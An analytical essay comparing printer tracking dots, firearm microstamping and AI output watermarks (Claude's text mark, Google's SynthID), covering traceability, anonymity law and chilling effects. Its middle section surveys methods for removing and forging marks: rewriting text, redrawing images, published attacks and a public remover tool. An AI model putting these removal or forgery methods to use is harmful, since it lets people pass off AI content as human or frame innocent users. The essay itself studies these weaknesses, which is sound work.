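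The system cost $1.4 million to set up, according to Capital News Service's *Lawmakers Consider Scrapping Signature Gun Program* (2005). NRA-ILA's *Maryland House Weighs Repealing Ballistic Database Law* (2005) gives the results that Colonel Thomas Hutchins, head of the state police, presented to legislators. The database held 43,729 cartridge cases. Investigators had searched it 208 times and found six matches, none of which had led to a prosecution. The state had by then spent about $2.5 million, or more than $400,000 per match. The gun lobby wanted the law repealed, and Hutchins had voted against it as a legislator, though he said he had supported the ballistics part. Glenn Ivey, a Prince George's County prosecutor, disagreed, saying the system had helped in a murder case that was still pending.

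The Maryland General Assembly's analysts later wrote that the image database "failed to function as designed" and that the state had stopped adding images in 2007. The law still required manufacturers to send cartridge cases, and the police kept collecting them. After new gun laws caused a rush of sales in 2013, the state police hired eight people to organise the 60,000 cartridge cases that arrived that year. The Washington Times (2015) reported an estimated lifetime cost of $5 million and 26 matches, or about $190,000 per match. Cox reported in *Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years*, for the Baltimore Sun, that Maryland ended the programme in 2015 without having solved a single criminal case through it.

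New York set up a similar database and stopped funding it in 2012 after it, too, had no success, according to a Baltimore Sun passage quoted in AllOutdoor's *Maryland has Dumped its “Gun Fingerprint” Cartridge Case Database*. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2015), called it a costly failure that never solved a crime. The association is not neutral, but its account of the lack of results matches the newspaper's.

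These failures are weaker evidence against microstamping than its opponents might like, because the software had to pick one pistol out of tens of thousands by comparing images of faint scratches, whereas an examiner can read a legible microstamp directly. But Hutchins also pointed out that guns found at crime scenes may not have been sold in Maryland, which left nothing to compare them with (Police Magazine, 2005). If only a quarter of crime guns had been in the database, three searches in four would have failed even with flawless software. A microstamping mandate for new pistols would begin with the same gap, because the guns already in circulation have no code.

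The registry also depended on people following the procedure. The state police found one instance in which a dealer had done the test firing instead of the manufacturer. Such a mix-up could put the wrong case in the envelope, and a later match would then lead to the wrong buyer.

### The record behind an AI image

An identifier in an AI image can be traced to a user only while the company that issued it keeps a log entry linking it to an account. If the company never logged the identifier or has deleted the entry, the identifier still shows that two copies are the same image.

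Suppose a user generates a fake photograph of a local politician on 1 March, and the company deletes its request logs after 90 days. If the police send in the image in April, the company can look up the account. If they send it in July, the decoder still recovers the number, but the log linking it to an account is gone. The date on a DocuColor page, by contrast, stays readable as long as the paper lasts, although the dealer may no longer have the buyer's name on file.

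The reverse mistake is to assume that every number is linked to a user's name. As with Paint's pictures, outsiders can't tell from the number whether the company recorded the user's account, only the prompt, or only the date and software version.

Many people also use AI models through other companies' products. If someone makes the fake photograph in a greeting-card app that rents an image model, the model provider's log may show only the app. The police then have to ask the app's maker for its records, much as the Dutch officers had to ask a distributor, but the app may not have required users to sign in.

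A successful search leads to an account, which several people may share. If five designers at a studio use one login and one of them makes a fake photograph, the provider can name only the studio and the person who pays the bill. To find out who made the photograph, somebody has to compare the internet address and device in the log with the designers' laptops, or ask them. Individual logins would help, as long as nobody shared a password.

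A hijacked account resembles a stolen pistol, except that its owner may not notice anything missing. But the provider's log may show a sudden login from an unfamiliar device in another country, which would support the owner's claim that someone else used the account. The code left by a firing pin can't provide similar support, because it is the same whoever pulls the trigger.

### Writing, editing and translating

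Claude's text watermark carries no identifier, so no one can use it to trace text to a user. That matters little when a student hands in an essay, since the student's name is on it. The teacher wants to know what the student did, and the watermark is poor evidence of that too.

The software marks Claude's words the same way whether the user asked for a new essay, a thorough rewrite of an old one or a translation, and the detector has no access to the user's instructions.

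Two students each hand in an 800-word essay in English. Marta wrote hers in Polish over two weeks and had Claude translate it. Tom gave Claude a one-sentence prompt and handed in the reply. With the simplified watermark used earlier, which produces 60% hits, both essays average a z-score of about 5.7. A teacher would be right to conclude that Claude produced the English wording of both. But a translated essay is as likely to get this score as one Claude wrote from a prompt, so the score should not change the teacher's opinion about how either essay was written. A teacher who thought there was a 70% chance that Marta had done her own work should still think so after the test.

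Scores in the middle are ambiguous in another way. An 800-word essay scores about 2.8 on average if Claude wrote half of it. The average is about the same if Claude wrote all of it and the student then changed roughly one word in eight, assuming each check depends on a word and the four before it. Testing the two halves separately might distinguish a student who pasted in the second half from one who made changes throughout. It would not distinguish Marta from Tom, because both their essays carry the mark from start to finish.

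Marta can settle the matter if she kept the Polish draft, preferably in a program that saves earlier versions. Her conversation with Claude would also help, because it would show that she entered the Polish text. If she has kept neither, the teacher can ask her to explain the argument in person, in whichever language she prefers.

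## Removing and forging marks

Marta had no reason to fight the watermark on her essay, because she could show a Polish draft. Other people want to get rid of a mark, or to put one where it doesn't belong. They have three methods:

- Removal: making a mark unreadable, either on the output or by disabling the part that produces it.
- Avoidance: using a source that never adds the mark.
- Forgery: putting a genuine-looking mark on an output that the marked source did not produce.

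Removal and avoidance both lead to missed marks, so the police lose a lead and a viewer learns nothing from an unmarked picture. Forgery leads to false matches, which make a mark weaker as proof. *VoxWatermark* (2026), a test of marks in synthetic speech, similarly warns that removal lets fakes through filters and forgery can frame innocent users. Engineers can make marks harder to remove, but that doesn't prevent avoidance.

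| | Removal | Avoidance | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour print | Extra dots scramble the code | Black-and-white printer | Dots copied from another printer's page |
| Cartridge case | Filed or replaced firing pin | Revolver or older pistol | Another gun's code engraved on a pin |
| AI text or image | Another model rewrites or redraws it | Model that adds no mark | Mark carried over into a new picture |

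### Hiding dots among dots

The simplest way to avoid the printer dots is not to print in colour. Peter Buck, who wrote a research paper on the dots, said in the comments on ScienceBlogs' *New information about the yellow dots code* (2018) that only pages printed in colour have them. Photocopying a marked page helps less. Buck thought the copier would add its own dots in slightly different places and leave the first set readable. He also found that column 10 of the Xerox code, which EFF's program ignored, records whether a machine printed the page or copied it.

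Removal took researchers longer. In 2014 Embar, McHough and Wesselman published "Printer watermark obfuscation". According to its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) reproduced in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, no law required companies to track their customers this way or stopped them from offering an opt-out.

In 2018 a team at TU Dresden released a tool that made it practical to opt out of the yellow dots that identify printers. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool extracts, analyses and anonymises the dots. The team worked from 1,286 prints made on 141 printers from 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018).

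Accounts differ on how many new patterns Richter and colleagues found. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) lists four patterns, of 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits, and calls all of them previously undiscovered, much as The Recycler did. The security firm Sophos counts four formats in all, and the researchers' own abstract claims only one new pattern. The abstract is probably right, since the DocuColor grid that EFF decoded in 2005 also holds 98 bits of data and is probably one of the four.

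The team saw no codes on pages from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines. But Brother was on the Secret Service's 2012 list of companies that had helped trace counterfeiters, so either some of its other models print dots or it helped in a different way.

A printer's dots are hard to remove from paper, but software can add more. In the DocuColor grid, the minute 20 is a column with dots in the rows worth 16 and 4. Filling all seven data positions makes the column add up to 127, whatever the minute was. The Dresden tool recognises which pattern a printer uses and adds dots that fit its layout, which makes the code meaningless.

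The project page for the tool, called *Deda*, explains that each mask fits only one printer, and advises users to check under a microscope that the mask covers the dots. The tool can't mask a pattern it doesn't recognise, or the newer marks without dots that EFF's informants hinted at. Anyone who examines a masked page can also see that the writer knew about the dots and tried to hide them, which could make an employer more suspicious. Richter built the tool to support freedom of speech, including the freedom to expose wrongdoing in companies and government.

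The same software can create a new dot pattern or copy one from another printer. The DocuColor code has no secret key, so anybody who can read it can also write it, and the parity bits catch only accidental errors. A forger could copy a regular supplier's dots onto a false invoice, which would defeat the check that van Beusekom and colleagues proposed. *How Watermarks Fail*, a Freedom to Tinker post about copy protection, ranks systems as weakest when they give each customer a different mark and tell everyone how to read it. The DocuColor dots have fit that description since 2005.

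Even if someone could forge the dots, a date of 2024 is still good evidence against the Pokémon cards, because no seller would fake a date that makes them worthless. But if a card had a date of 1996, a buyer would have to ask whether someone had added the dots.

### Unmarked pistols and planted cases

Opponents of microstamping told the New York Times that criminals could file off the code or replace the firing pin, and that revolvers don't eject their cases (article reposted as *Method to Track Firearm Use Is Stalled by Foes*, 2012).

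Replacing a firing pin is easy. The Davis researchers did it in minutes, and unmarked pins already exist for any model sold before a mandate. The Coalition to Stop Gun Violence's *Microstamping Proves Its Worth* (2009) answered this objection by pointing out that the pin also carries notches and bars, and that the breech face, the metal behind the cartridge, carries marks of its own. That answer was reasonable under California's 2007 law, which required the code in at least two places. But Howitt and colleagues could not decode the notches and found the bars unreliable, and the 2023 law (text in CalMatters' *SB 452*, 2023) requires a microstamp in only one place on the case.

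Older guns are a bigger gap. The California law exempts pistols that were made or had reached a dealer before 2028, and private sales that go through a dealer. If new marked pistols replaced 5% of the unmarked ones in criminal use every year, about 40% of pistols in criminal use would have a code after ten years, and a shooter could still avoid leaving one by choosing an unmarked pistol.

Supporters answer that many shooters don't take precautions. They have little direct evidence for this, but The Smoking Gun points out that spent cases are much more likely than guns to turn up at the scene of a violent crime, which suggests that shooters who take the gun away often leave the cases. But an ordinary case doesn't lead to a buyer's name, and shooters would have more reason to pick up their cases if they knew that the stamps could identify the buyer. Collecting cases isn't easy, though, because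 a semi-automatic pistol throws them clear and the shooter usually wants to leave.

Tasers are a closer comparison because they scatter small coded tags when fired. A reader's comment under *What Information Are Stun Guns Recording?* (Schneier, 2014) retells a television report about a man whom police traced by asking the company who had bought the device. This is a second-hand story about one man, but it is an example of a coded mark that helped police trace someone who apparently had not heard of it.

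The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, which opposes microstamping, warns that criminals could collect stamped cases at a shooting range and scatter them at a crime scene. This isn't strictly forgery, because the code is genuine and the pistol did fire the case, but somewhere else. Nobody has had the chance to try it with microstamps, because practically no guns have them.

Planted cases would have to be the right calibre for the bullets, and if the shooter's own pistol dropped cases too, the police would find two codes and wonder why. A revolver keeps its cases, so a shooter using one would leave only the planted ones. Criminals can already plant cases to mislead an examiner who compares scratches, but those scratches usually lead to another case on file, while a microstamp would lead detectives straight to an innocent buyer. That is a strong reason not to convict anyone on a microstamp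 alone, but a weaker reason not to follow one up, because the buyer may have an alibi or remember leaving cases at the range.

### Rewriting text and redrawing pictures

In theory, a determined attacker can remove any AI watermark if two assumptions hold. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved this in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). The assumptions are:

1. The attacker can tell whether a changed version is still as good as the original.
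2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them in a row can reach any part of the range of good answers.

The attacker, who doesn't need to know the secret key, changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats. Eventually the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, and it matches the key no better than human writing would. The proof rules out a watermark that nobody with limited computing power can remove without noticeably harming the content, but not one that is tedious to remove. The first assumption may also fail for a long novel, whose quality is hard to judge. But as AI gets better at judging and rewriting, both assumptions will hold more often.

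Removing a watermark from real text takes much less work. With the simplified watermark described earlier, replacing four words in ten at random leaves only about 8% of the words (0.6⁵) unchanged and still preceded by their original four words. For a 400-word text that averaged z = 4, the average would then fall to about 0.3.

Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, built the first version of a tool for removing Claude's watermark in about five hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. The tool strips out hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Only the rewriting can affect the watermark, because Claude's text mark uses no hidden characters. More than 14,000 developers have starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meyer doesn't guarantee that the mark is gone, and most users can't check because Anthropic's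 detector is still in private preview.

Meyer supports content attribution but objects that this technique "treats authorship as a binary thing", marking text whether Claude wrote it or only helped to edit it. Meyer is right that a zero-bit mark can't express degrees of authorship. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the law scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) argues that readers' wrong assumptions about a mark are a problem of social norms more than Anthropic's fault. Like Meyer, Edwards prefers C2PA, but she points out that text loses its metadata as soon as somebody pastes it into an email.

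In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one way of scoring a text in SynthID-Text, which averages the evidence from all rounds of the tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. They report that their attack breaks the watermark completely without access to the system's internals. Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic has not described how its detector scores a text, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack would work on Claude's mark.

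The usual way to remove a mark from an image is to have a second, unmarked model redraw the picture. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such attacks on nine watermarking schemes, with 100 pictures for each. Its own attack needs no access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. Across the eight schemes that carry a payload, the attack cut the share of bits read correctly from 99.8% to 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

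They also retested UnMarker, a 2025 attack claimed to work on any image watermark. It is not universal, since the detectors still read 91.8% of the bits on average after UnMarker, but it does work on Google's SynthID. UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per picture on a data-centre chip, while a faster version of MarkNull took half a second.

Cao and colleagues tried nine attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, using the Gemini app to check for the SynthID mark. Eight of the attacks, including UnMarker, removed the mark from every picture, and the ninth removed it from none. The sample is as small as California's twenty cartridge cases, but the results are enough to conclude that SynthID doesn't withstand a deliberate attacker. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's own results, because its 30 edits imitated the changes pictures undergo in ordinary use.

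Removing a mark alters the picture. For a mild version of MarkNull, the reported difference works out to about 14 steps on a brightness scale of 255 for a typical pixel. This change hardly matters for a fake news photograph, but it could matter to an artist.

Another attack adds a second watermark. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) explains that embedding and removing a mark are nearly the same computation, since each finds a small change that moves the detector's reading. A new mark can therefore erase or replace the old one. If the old mark contained an account number, replacing it could hide the user or point to somebody else.

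Removing a mark may itself leave traces. Cao and colleagues propose detecting their own attack by having a model reconstruct the suspect picture, because the model reconstructs an attacked picture less accurately than a clean one.

### Models that add no mark

Many people never need a removal tool. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, notes that some commercial image generators don't add marks, and that models with downloadable weights produce unmarked output when people run them at home. For text, the software that picks each word applies the watermark, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls whether the text is marked. Developer settings can also weaken the mark in some hosted models, including six of Anthropic's older ones.

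*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) measured how many pictures from OpenAI's popular GPT-Image-2 model had SynthID marks when the company was starting to add them. Of 200 pictures from the model, 36 had the mark, and none of 200 real photographs did.

In that sample, every marked picture was from AI. Of the 364 unmarked pictures, 164 (45%) were also from AI, only slightly below the 50% in the whole sample. If 95% of the AI pictures had been marked, only about 5% of the unmarked ones would have been from AI, and people could reasonably have begun to trust unmarked pictures. A faker who removed a mark would then benefit from that trust, so each successful removal does more damage as more AI pictures are marked.

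### Forged AI marks

A forged mark can attribute a vile picture to a company's model or make a real photograph look like AI output. The second use may be more useful to a politician caught on camera, who already has an incentive to call genuine evidence fake.

Some image generators start from random noise and hide the mark in that noise. An attacker can use a different, public model to estimate the starting noise of a marked picture, then use that noise to generate a new picture from a new description, and the new picture will carry the mark too. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested an existing scheme designed so that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and found that its detector accepted up to 46% of such forgeries. The rejected ones looked like ordinary unmarked pictures, so the generator's company would not know of the attack. *Reject and Report* proposes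 a detector that also reports forgeries, so that the company can change its key or investigate.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a defence that takes fewer resources. Forged pictures of this kind have small geometric distortions, which a company can screen for before it runs its ordinary detector.

Defending against removal and forgery at once is hard because removal pushes a marked picture's score below the detector's threshold, while forgery pushes another picture's score above it. Lowering the threshold to catch damaged marks therefore lets in more forgeries. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) describes this trade-off and reports a design that reached 99.0% accuracy under removal and 96.3% under forgery. The developers ran those tests themselves, and attackers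 have had little time to study the design.

It is less clear whether anyone can forge SynthID. AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* reports that a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed in 2026 to have found its pattern by averaging about 200 Gemini pictures, and said the mark could be weakened or inserted into other images. Google denied that the tool could systematically remove the mark, but the denial, as quoted, doesn't mention insertion. Averaging works best when every picture carries the same mark, and Google DeepMind designed SynthID to avoid that, so the claim needs an independent test.

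Forged marks can also mislead detectors that were not designed to look for marks. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) trained a fake-voice detector on recordings in which the fakes had watermarks, and the detector learned to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery. It then classified real voices as fake when a watermark was added, and fake voices as real when the watermark was removed. A detector trained on recordings without watermarks did not make these mistakes.

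### Do marks burden only the honest?

Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who built a free remover, wrote that "AI watermarks punish normal users, not bad actors". Opponents of microstamping make a similar case about gun owners. The full argument runs:

1. People who mean harm can remove or avoid the mark at little cost.
2. They will do so.
3. Honest people will not.
4. A mark that only honest people carry costs them something and achieves nothing.
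5. So marks burden only the honest, and achieve nothing.

The first premise is mostly true. People who know about the mark can remove or avoid it with a sharpening stone, a black-and-white printer or a free program.

The second is much weaker. Whoever printed the supposed 1990s Pokémon cards had good reason to hide the dots, but left them readable on many cards almost twenty years after EFF published the code. Offenders can be ignorant, hurried or overconfident, and a single mistake can leave a readable mark.

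Honest people sometimes remove marks too. Many of those who starred Meyer's project presumably have nothing to hide, but dislike the mark or fear what readers will conclude from it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to tidy up a release that a person wrote, and may find an AI signature on it. The mark does burden such users, though the burden varies with how much of the wording Claude chose.

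Marks that can be removed can still help catch careless offenders. Suppose 40% of crime pistols had microstamps, 80% of shooters took no precautions, and 54% of cases showed a complete code, as in Krivosta's test. The police could then read a full code from a single case in about 17% of shootings. That is a modest return, and the code would lead only to the gun's first buyer. Lawmakers have to weigh this benefit against the cost. NRA-ILA's *Micro-stamping and Ballistic Fingerprinting* quotes a gun industry estimate of well over $200 per gun. The Howitt team paid about $250 per pin, but for a batch of only 14, so mass production should cost much less.

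The argument also fails for labelling at scale, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as a sign of authenticity. Most people who post AI pictures aren't trying to deceive anyone, and labels on their pictures are useful even if every fraudster removes theirs. But if a platform started to trust unmarked pictures, fraudsters would gain and the argument would be largely right.

The argument mostly succeeds for proving guilt. Careful offenders leave no mark or somebody else's, so the marks presented in court point to careless offenders and to people who have been unlucky or framed. A prosecutor needs other evidence to tell these groups apart, and a defendant can't prove innocence by showing that a mark is missing.

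### Laws against tampering

California's SB 452 makes it a misdemeanour to modify a marked pistol or its stamping part with the intent to prevent a microstamp. A first offence carries up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Repeat offenders face up to a year and $2,000. Owners may replace a damaged part with another valid one, or replace a part for "a legitimate sporting purpose", but the law doesn't clearly require the sporting part to leave a stamp.

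Six months in jail for modifying a pistol won't deter someone planning a murder. The offence could help police who find a filed pin before any shooting, but it covers the person who modified the pistol, not someone who merely carries it. Someone caught with a stolen gun can blame an earlier owner. The law also lets courts impose a penalty of $10,000 per gun on anyone who knowingly or recklessly certifies falsely that a gun has microstamping, which protects the registry from bad entries at the start.

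European law makes providers responsible for marking AI output. The AI Act does not expressly forbid other people to remove a watermark, Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told Business Insider, as The Next Web reports. But if a removal tool uses AI to rewrite the text, its provider may have to mark the result. California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to leave marks in place where technically feasible. Lilian Edwards says it has no criminal provisions for individual developers such as Meyer.

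Contracts may prohibit more than the statutes do. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University thinks that Anthropic's terms don't appear to bar making or sharing removal tools, while Lilian Edwards thinks a ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" could be read to cover them. Both may be right, since the clause is vague and no court has interpreted it. Anthropic also forbids users to pass off Claude's output as human work, so a student who strips the mark from an essay and hands it in could break that rule whether or not the tool itself is allowed. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply tools for hacking, but Edwards expects that prosecutors would struggle to prove the necessary intent against someone like Meyer.

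Removing a mark can count against the person who did it, even where removal is legal. Edwards expects copyright lawyers and consumer protection authorities to treat evidence that someone used a removal tool as "quite a smoking gun". It would be strong evidence against a seller who advertised handmade illustrations and had run each one through a remover, but it would prove very little against a novelist who used Claude to fix commas and removed the mark out of fear for their reputation.

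## Anonymity and chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or activity for fear that somebody will identify or penalise them. Examples include a nurse who decides not to print a leaflet about conditions in her hospital and a student who keeps an essay off his blog because Claude translated it. A counterfeiter who stops printing banknotes is not an example, since forging money is a crime. A chilling effect is a bigger loss than when a novelist strips the watermark from a manuscript to protect their reputation, because the novelist still publishes the book.

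The nurse fears identification, because her managers might trace the leaflet to her. The student, whose name would be on the essay anyway, fears stigma, because readers may think less of him for using AI. A zero-bit mark like Claude's can cause only the fear of stigma, because nothing in it leads to a person. An identifying mark in an AI picture can cause both fears, because it shows that AI made the picture and may show whose account requested it. Removing the account number from the mark would reassure someone in the nurse's position but would not help the student.

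### Unsigned leaflets in court

American law on anonymous speech grew out of disputes about printed material. Los Angeles used to ban any handbill without the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed it. A man named Talley handed out leaflets urging a boycott of shops whose suppliers refused equal job opportunities to Black, Mexican and Asian workers. A court fined him $10 because the leaflets gave only an organisation's name, a post office box and a telephone number.

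In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a Los Angeles ordinance banning anonymous handbills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that identification and fear of reprisal might deter "perfectly peaceful discussions of public matters of importance". He cited John Lilburne, whom English authorities whipped for refusing to answer questions about the secret distribution of books, and the Federalist Papers, which argued for the US Constitution under fictitious names.

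Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, replied that Talley had not shown that signing the leaflets would harm him. Clark thought a court needs evidence that a law restrains speech before striking it down on that ground. Black was willing to infer the restraint from the past treatment of dissenters. Much of the disagreement about hidden marks is also about whether critics must prove a chilling effect or may presume one.

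The U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended the protection to election material. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting. Ohio fined her $100 because some were unsigned. The state argued that its rule helped prevent fraud and libel and gave voters useful information. According to the Federal Election Commission's summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, the Court answered that Ohio had other laws against fraud, and that a private citizen's name means nothing to a reader who has never heard of her. In dissent, Scalia (1995), in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, objected that every state except California had some law of this kind. Courts still rely on the older ruling. Syfert's *Talley v. California*, a record of later citations, lists a 2025 decision by a federal court in Georgia, NetChoice v. Carr,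 that quotes Black on anonymous pamphlets.

These rulings restrain governments, and no American law required printer manufacturers to add dots, so EFF complained in 2008 of an "end run" around the right to anonymous speech. The leaflet laws also required a name visible to every reader, while the dots reveal a number only to the few people who look for it. In McIntyre the Court accepted that reporting campaign spending to the authorities intrudes less than signing everything one writes about an election. A defender of the dots could argue that a hidden serial number is closer to such a report. But Lilburne was hiding from the government, and letting only the police trace the mark to a buyer would not protect a dissenter like him.

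In Europe, Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer tracking was legal. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied on 23 January 2008 in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (Frattini, 2008) that he knew of no European or national law specifically about tracking in printers. He added that the information on a page is not necessarily personal data, but that if it allowed someone to identify individuals, it might violate their rights to privacy and data protection, and the 1995 data protection directive would apply whatever the technology.

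Frattini did not find a breach. The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008) explains that Hassi's question contained no information showing that anyone used the dots to identify people. Europol, the EU's police agency, could have supplied such information, because in 2007 it was handling requests to trace documents through the dots.

### The visit from the Secret Service

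Computing Culture's *Seeing Yellow* (2007), a post by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that a man called his printer's manufacturer to ask how to turn off the tracking dots. The Secret Service then visited him to ask why he didn't want to be tracked. The post names neither the man nor the manufacturer, and gives no source. It announced a campaign website that urged other printer owners to make the same call.

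The hardware engineer bunnie repeated the story in *Your Printer Is Spying on You, Part II* after an e-mail from one of the campaigners. A reader replied that he could find it only on the campaign's site, and bunnie admitted that this was a fair question. EFF's Seth Schoen then wrote that he had corresponded with the person visited. He explained that there was no public record because no charges or lawsuit had followed and neither side had issued a press release.

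The story therefore rests on one unnamed person's account, passed on by a small circle of activists. EFF had worked on the campaign with the MIT researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, so EFF and the campaign are not independent sources. Some visit probably took place, since Schoen had a good record on the dots and first-hand contact, and a quiet visit would leave no court papers. But outsiders cannot check whether the call prompted it, and the agents may have had other reasons to be interested in the man. A tally of what happened to everyone who followed the campaign's advice would have been better evidence than one visit.

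The story could also deter people from calling their manufacturer even if it were false.

### What has to be true for a mark to chill speech

The claim that hidden marks chill speech depends on three premises:

1. People know that the mark exists.
2. They believe that it can identify them, or expose them as AI users.
3. Because of this belief, they withhold lawful speech.
4. So the mark chills lawful speech.

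The first two premises concern what people think, which may differ from what the mark can do. While the dots were secret, they couldn't deter a pamphleteer, even though they could expose one. Once the dots became public knowledge, people had a chance to protect themselves, but a chilling effect also became possible. A mark that holds no personal information can still keep someone from speaking if they wrongly think it does.

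Knowledge of the dots spread slowly. Computing Culture still called them "little-known" in July 2007, almost three years after the Dutch story, and The Register called the system "little-noticed" the following year. These descriptions are the impressions of journalists and activists, not survey results. Claude's watermark, by contrast, made international news within days.

People who know about the dots have good reason to believe that the dots can be traced to a person, at least with the manufacturer's help. Danny O'Brien of EFF told The Register that Chinese authorities might trace unwelcome leaflets to a particular suburb or print shop. Many people believe that the dots led investigators to Reality Winner. Nothing in the official record supports this, but the belief has probably frightened more people than any confirmed case.

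The best evidence that people hold back when they learn of surveillance comes from outside printing. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency became world news. Visits fell by nearly 30%. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google data over the same period and found that searches people thought might get them into trouble with the US government also fell. Reading an encyclopaedia and searching the web are lawful, so these are chilling effects in the strict sense.

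Neither result measures how much printer dots deter people. Snowden's disclosures were widely reported, and internet users could easily imagine an agency watching them as they browsed. The dots matter only if somebody later picks up a page and wants to know who printed it.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the dots affect what people print. In 2005 EFF listed people the government could identify from the dots, including makers of political pamphlets, organisers of lawful protests and people writing about private medical conditions. It gave no example of a pamphlet that went unprinted and no estimate of how many there might be. Unprinted leaflets leave no record, but researchers could run an experiment. They could tell half of a group of volunteers about the dots, ask everyone to print a leaflet criticising a local official, and compare how many in each half refused. Until somebody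 does this, the case against the dots rests, like Black's, on history and on what a frightened person would reasonably do.

### Cancelled Claude subscriptions

Claude's watermark produced more evidence in a week than printer dots had in twenty years, though most of it concerns stigma. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) described "a noticeable wave" of departures, but the known numbers are small. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reports that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled, giving the watermark as a reason. Business Insider interviewed four people who had left.

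Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the summary gives no figures. But Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so several dozen angry people, or even several hundred, could leave without changing the trend.

Those who explained their decision mostly disliked a lasting mark on their work and worried that their use of AI would show up in client projects. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that text he had written himself would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations, which could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict AI rules.

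He was right about translation but probably wrong about spelling. He had to guess, because he cancelled on Wednesday 12 August, two days before Anthropic explained the difference. On 14 August the company was still writing about what "future Claude models" would do, so some of the people who cancelled had probably never received a watermarked sentence and were reacting to an announcement.

Villarroya kept writing and using AI, but moved to Cursor and Grok. A customer who switches suppliers avoids the mark without saying any less, so the cancellations are weak evidence of a chilling effect, even if every post on X was sincere. The cancellations also had other causes. InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian report from September, lists the hidden marking among the main reasons for discontent, along with new restrictions on outside agent software, usage limits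 that ran out quickly, and features that rivals had and Claude lacked.

Search Engine Journal reports that in a similar, earlier survey by OpenAI, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if the company added a watermark, and that OpenAI then dropped the plan. People often threaten to leave a service and then stay, so the 30% figure is a better measure of dislike than of how many users would actually cut back.

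Switching services to avoid marking has also become less useful. By the end of July 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in signing the part of the EU's code of practice on marking. When most large services mark their text, each company has less reason to fear losing customers, but writers who worry about marking have fewer alternatives. Someone who depends on AI to write fluent English may then have to choose between marked text and no text, which could create a real chilling effect.

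Some of the anger was unrelated to fear. In *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, Koebler (2026) shared Gruber's objection that synonyms aren't interchangeable, but realised while writing that he mainly objected to AI-generated text altogether.

### Who pays for the stigma

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found evidence of a stigma around AI use in 13 experiments, reported in 2025, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. A watermark lets whoever runs the detector, rather than the writer, decide whether to disclose the use of AI.

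Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the people hurt most will be those with the best reasons to use these tools, such as non-native English speakers and some disabled people. Like Meyer, he objects that the mark is all or nothing, and contrasts it with the REAL Rating, a scale from one to five for how much AI went into a piece of work. He fears the detector will end up in the hands of people who are hostile to any use of AI and want someone to accuse.

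Suppose a company receives 1,000 letters of application, and Claude produced the wording of 300. For 200 of these, the applicant wrote the letter in another language and had Claude translate it. For the other 100, the applicant typed a one-line prompt and sent the result. If a manager rejects every letter in which a detector finds the watermark, and the detector finds all 300, two-thirds of the rejected applicants did the thinking themselves. The detector made no mistakes, so a lower error rate would not help those applicants.

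For non-native speakers who write without AI, though, a watermark test is fairer than software that judges style, because it doesn't penalise simple vocabulary. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven style-judging programs on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the programs wrongly classed about 61% of the essays as AI text. Non-native speakers who have Claude translate for them, however, are more exposed under a watermark test.

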